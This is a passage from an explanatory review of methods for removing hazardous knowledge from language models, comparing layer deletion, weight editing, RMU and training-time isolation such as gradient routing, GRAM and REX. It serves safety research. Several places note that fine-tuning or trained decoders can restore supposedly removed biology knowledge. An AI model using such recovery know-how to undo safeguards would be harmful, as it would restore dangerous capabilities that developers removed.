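A developer could use findings about depth to remove a hazardous ability by deleting the layers it needs or by editing the weights in a few layers. A developer who controls the training can also train the ability into one part of the network and then remove that part. The evidence is weakest for deleting layers. Training a removable part has worked best so far, but it makes little use of findings about depth.

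### What counts as a successful removal

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, set two goals. The model should lose the chosen knowledge or behaviour, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change. A removal that meets both goals is selective. (The selectivity of a probe, described earlier, is a different measure.)

Unrelated tasks are too easy a test of whether a removal is selective, though. Suppose a model scores 65% on hazardous biology questions, 70% on ordinary biology and 70% on history, with four options per question. After a removal, it scores 30%, 32% and 70%. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, the model has kept an eighth of its hazardous knowledge, about a sixth of its ordinary biology and all of its history. A test that used only history would miss the loss in ordinary biology, so a fair test needs harmless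 questions close to the hazardous ones in subject, format and length of answer.

Developers may be unable to remove every hazardous ability while keeping every harmless one. Barez and colleagues point out that the same knowledge of chemistry or cybersecurity can be used for good or harm, and that a model may rebuild a lost ability from harmless facts it still has. For example, a model that has lost one route to a dangerous substance might derive another, and preserving more ordinary chemistry gives it more material for doing so.

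### Deleting the layers an ability needs

The deletion experiments described earlier suggest that deleting whole layers would be a poor way to remove a hazardous ability selectively. This is an inference, because those experiments used harmless tasks.

Every layer processes every token of every text. To answer a question about a dangerous virus, a model has to combine word fragments into names, retrieve facts about them, bring those facts to the position where it answers, and choose an option. A question about a vaccine needs the same steps, so a layer that is necessary for one is probably necessary for the other. When removing a layer affected some tests more than others, the difference seemed to depend more on the form of the questions than on their subject. Removing layer 17 of Llama3-8B affected results on MMLU and a set of science questions, but hardly affected results on two tests whose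 questions had only two options.

Shortened models often keep their multiple-choice scores after losing much of their ability to do written mathematics and write code. WMDP is a multiple-choice test, so a developer who deleted layers until the WMDP score fell would probably have ruined those harmless abilities first. Healing might restore them, but it could also restore the hazardous ability.

The best argument for deleting layers is Su and colleagues' finding that different layers matter for predicting Wikipedia text and for answering MMLU questions. A developer could search in the same way for a set of layers whose removal lowers WMDP scores but preserves ordinary biology. This may be harder, because hazardous and ordinary biology probably share far more computation than the two tasks in that study. The developer would also have to test whole sets of layers, because the effect of removing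 several layers isn't the sum of the effects of removing each one. A convincing result would need new questions, written answers and a check on refusals, since one Ouro model lost its refusals faster than its mathematical ability when it ran fewer loops.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Editing changes some of the weights and leaves the layers in place, so it could be much more precise. The obvious plan is to find where the model stores a fact and change the weights there. Kevin Meng and colleagues followed this plan in 2022 with causal tracing, the test that adds noise and then restores clean vectors. Hase and colleagues express the result at each layer as a share of the lost probability:

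tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(clean) − p(noisy))

In the Space Needle prompt, a layer would have an effect of about 0.5 if its vectors brought the probability of "Seattle" back to half its original value.

The effects in GPT-J, averaged over many facts, pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, therefore changes one weight matrix in the layer 6 MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. On average, this edit achieved 99% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability.

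Hase and colleagues found that edits at layer 6 worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13), the opposite of what we would expect if tracing finds where each fact is stored. Correlations were near zero at most other layers. But ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The strong influence of layer choice that they report probably comes mostly from the poor results at the last layer.

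Removing a hazard means erasing knowledge rather than replacing it, so a more relevant test is the one where they edit the model to lower the probability of the true answer. Tracing was again almost useless. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, it explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in success.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit may leave the original knowledge elsewhere in the weights, which matters much more when that knowledge is hazardous than when it is outdated. Their tests covered short factual prompts in two older models, so the result may not hold for an ability that draws on thousands of facts.

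*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) instead proposes choosing the layer by separating the MLPs that look up a fact from the later components that extract it for the answer. It hypothesizes that edits to the lookup should be more robust, because a fact that remains in the residual stream could still reach the output by another path. This fits the Beats Music example, in which early MLPs supply many attributes of the company and later attention picks one.

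Such proposals are hard to judge because nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact. Checking one localization method against another shows only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the storage location before the model learns the facts, so researchers have a known answer to compare with.

### How RMU chooses a layer

RMU, the unlearning method introduced with WMDP, doesn't depend on knowing where the facts are. It trains the model to produce a meaningless vector at one layer whenever the text is hazardous. If h(t) is the vector for token t at that layer, RMU minimizes

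loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α · average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary text

Here u is a random direction that stays fixed during training, c sets the length of the target vector, h₀(t) is the original model's vector, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the vectors for all hazardous tokens towards the same point, so the layers above can no longer distinguish them. The second term keeps the vectors for ordinary text close to h₀(t).

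*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) reports that the original RMU updated weights in three consecutive layers, selected by trying different settings. These are therefore the layers where the method worked best, which is not evidence that the model stores the knowledge there.

### Shallow, middle and deep edits

Li and colleagues tested how much the layer matters when a model has the same knowledge in several languages. High-school chemistry stood in for hazardous knowledge, and history and law were the subjects to keep. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the test questions themselves in seven languages, so that it had something to forget. They then applied RMU to one layer at a time, using only English, Spanish and Portuguese. These are averages of the scores they report for each language:

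| Layer edited | Chemistry, all seven languages | History and law, the three training languages | History and law, the other four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 69% | 52% |
| 2 | 1% | 47% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 62% | 32% |
| 9 | 1% | 65% | 47% |
| 16 | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| 30 | 74% | 69% | 52% |

The edit at layer 2 removed the chemistry knowledge, but the model could then answer almost nothing in German, French, Hindi or Italian. Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers hold general representations that all the languages need. Editing layer 9 or 16 removed the chemistry knowledge in all seven languages with modest damage to other abilities. To find such layers without trying them all, they looked for layers where the same question produces similar vectors in different languages. In Llama, these were layers 8 to 23.

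RMU training failed at layer 30 and seems to have barely changed the model. The history and law scores afterward were identical to the originals in every language, and no chemistry score moved by more than four points. The training still failed when Li and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of steps. The experiment shows that RMU doesn't work at that depth, but it can't show which abilities the model would keep after a successful edit there.

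Li and colleagues also used the logit lens to check whether the chemistry knowledge had disappeared from the intermediate vectors. For English questions, the probability of the correct answer fell from 29.4% to 1.5% after the edit at layer 9 but stayed at 29.4% after the edit at layer 30. They conclude that the layer 9 edit removed the knowledge itself.

I think the figures support a weaker conclusion, that the middle edits removed the chemistry from the readout but perhaps not from the model. The questions have four options, so a model that knew no chemistry but still answered in the right form should give the correct letter a probability of about 25%. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave it 23.0%. The fall to 1.5% and the accuracies of 0% to 2%, which are far below guessing, suggest that the edited model no longer produces a normal answer to a chemistry question. RMU's scrambled vectors would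 have this effect. The edit also changed the weights of only one layer, so any facts in the other 31 must still be there, and trained decoders have recovered answers from the intermediate layers of another model after RMU.

The best depth also varied between methods and models:

- With SimNPO, which makes the unwanted answers less likely, an edit at layer 2 did little harm. The average score on history and law fell only from 59% to 55%.
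- With SLUG, which changes the weights in a single step, the chosen layer gave poor results. Chemistry stayed at 35%, while history and law fell to 31%.
- In Qwen-2.5-7B, RMU left chemistry at 16% at the chosen layer, 19. At layer 12, which the selection rule had excluded, it left only 2% and cost less than two further points in history and law.

The middle of the network therefore looks like a promising place to edit, but the rule for choosing the exact layer is not yet reliable. The study kept history and law, which are far from chemistry, so testing physics and biology would have shown more about how selective the edit is. A good score straight after an edit may not last, because further training can quickly restore knowledge that a model seemed to have unlearned.

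### Training an ability into a removable part

Removing hazardous knowledge by editing a model is hard partly because useful knowledge shares the same weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed. With all three methods, models that kept the two kinds of knowledge more separate had a better trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge. Developers might therefore do better to separate the two during training.

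In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) controlled which weights learn from which text. In ordinary training, the gradient determines how every weight changes after each batch of text. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text, so the model learns about a chosen subject mainly in a few reserved units. The whole network still takes part in each prediction. After training, the developer deletes the reserved units.

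In the largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units at first harmed the model broadly, raising loss by 1.69 nats on biology texts from WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair the damage, and on two of the biology texts to see how easily the knowledge returned. After that, loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level on biology and 0.03 on web text. Loss rose more on biology, as intended, but the difference is small, and loss alone doesn't show which virology questions the model could still answer.

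The loss on biology remained almost as high when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the method had affected more than those words. They call this absorption. Once the reserved units have learned something about viruses, they also help to predict other text about viruses, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. This could be a major advantage over filtering hazardous texts out of the training data, because the network still learns from any texts the filter misses.

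### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version at Anthropic, called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units. Training followed three rules:

- On articles labelled as biology, only the reserved part learns.
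- On a random tenth of the other articles, the model runs without the reserved part, so that it learns to manage without it.
- On the remaining articles, the whole model trains as usual.

Setting the reserved weights to zero then removes the biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues compared the resulting masked model with two models trained on filtered data. The narrow filter removed only the biology articles, and the broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same loss on general topics, the masked model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model, as intended. Masking slowed general learning by about 5%. In the subjects closest to biology, the masked model did worse than the model trained with the narrow filter but better than the one trained with the broad filter, so it also lost some harmless knowledge of related subjects.

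Shilov and colleagues also retrained each model on biology until it predicted the subject as well as a model that had never lost it. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the narrow filter, and 350 after either the broad filter or selective masking. Part of the masked model's resistance to retraining may come from its slightly weaker general performance. When they corrected for this, its later progress matched that of the model trained with the narrow filter. It was still about as hard to retrain as a model that had never read the biology articles.

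In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues measured how well masking works when labels are missing. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as a model trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

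These models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so the evidence concerns how well they predict biology articles and Spanish stories. Applying it to hazardous abilities is an extrapolation.

### Modules for several subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, keeps the usual MLP in each layer and adds a small extra one for each restricted subject:

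output = core(x) + m₁ · E₁(x) + m₂ · E₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. After one training run, the developer could offer the public the model with every module off and offer a virology laboratory the same model with the virology module on.

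Roland and colleagues measured the remaining ability using a compute ratio, the share of ordinary training after which an unmodified model reaches the same loss. In a test on children's stories, the ratio averaged 0.95 for topics whose modules were left on and was 0.61 for one topic whose module was removed. The corresponding figures for separate models trained on filtered data were 0.96 and 0.65. The ratio for a removed topic stays well above zero because general skill in English also helps predict a story on that topic.

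Absorption made a clear difference when half the training data had no subject labels. Models with 800 million parameters scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. With complete labels, GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. With both methods, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as models grew.

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a restricted ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also have not tested how later instruction training would affect the modules. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary and has not applied GRAM to its production models.

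### Moving existing knowledge into removable experts

Gradient routing, selective masking and GRAM all require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, published in October, start from a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to every one of these layers and proceeds in three steps:

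1. It copies the experts that hazardous text uses more often than ordinary text does, and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the new experts only on hazardous text and the original ones only on ordinary text, while the router learns to send hazardous tokens to the new experts.
3. It deletes the new experts and applies a light form of RMU to the rest of the model.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, followed by the change in MMLU over the whole procedure:

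| Model | Original | After deleting the new experts | After RMU as well | MMLU, original → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 82.4% → 77.2% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 85.0% → 81.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 74.3% → 68.7% |

Deleting the new experts left most of the knowledge in place, and the rest of the reduction came from RMU. Still, in Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random lowered it only to 78.9%.

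Jin and colleagues also put the new experts back after the RMU step. In Qwen3.5, this raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and they conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts. Their results for Intern-S2 suggest that this is only partly true, because removing the same experts from that model lowered the score by 15.1 points before the RMU step and by 32.3 points after it. The drop is probably larger after RMU because the router sends biology tokens through the new experts when they are present, bypassing some of the weights that RMU has disrupted.

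The small drop in the overall MMLU score hides a large loss in the subjects most closely related to the hazard. On ten biology and health subjects, the final version of Intern-S2 scored 68.2%, compared with 85.8% for a version that had received only the RMU step. On all the other subjects, the final version scored 83.2% and the RMU-only version 84.2%. The ten subjects make up only 15% of MMLU, so a loss of nearly 18 points in them lowers the total by less than three. REX therefore has little effect on subjects such as history and law, but it considerably weakens the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

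Its main advantage appears after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material, and measured WMDP biology again:

| Model | RMU only | REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | REX, fine-tuned with the new experts, then deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78.8% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 81.0% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
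| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71.5% | 55.7% | 41.3% |

The last column applies to a developer who finishes all the training before deleting the experts and releasing the model. People who download the public version don't have those experts, so the middle column is a better guide to what their own fine-tuning might do. Scores in that column are 22 to 35 points higher than before fine-tuning, even though the training material was unrelated to hazards. The removal held up better in cybersecurity, where scores ended at about 36% without the new experts and between 27% and 34% with them.

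All four methods isolate a group of weights, not a range of depths. Selective masking, GRAM and REX place removable parts throughout the network, and the virology test of gradient routing used eight layers. Deleting one layer from any of these models would remove only a fraction of the reserved weights, and would also remove everything else that layer does. The developers also chose these locations before training, so the results don't show that an ordinary model keeps a hazardous ability in any one place.
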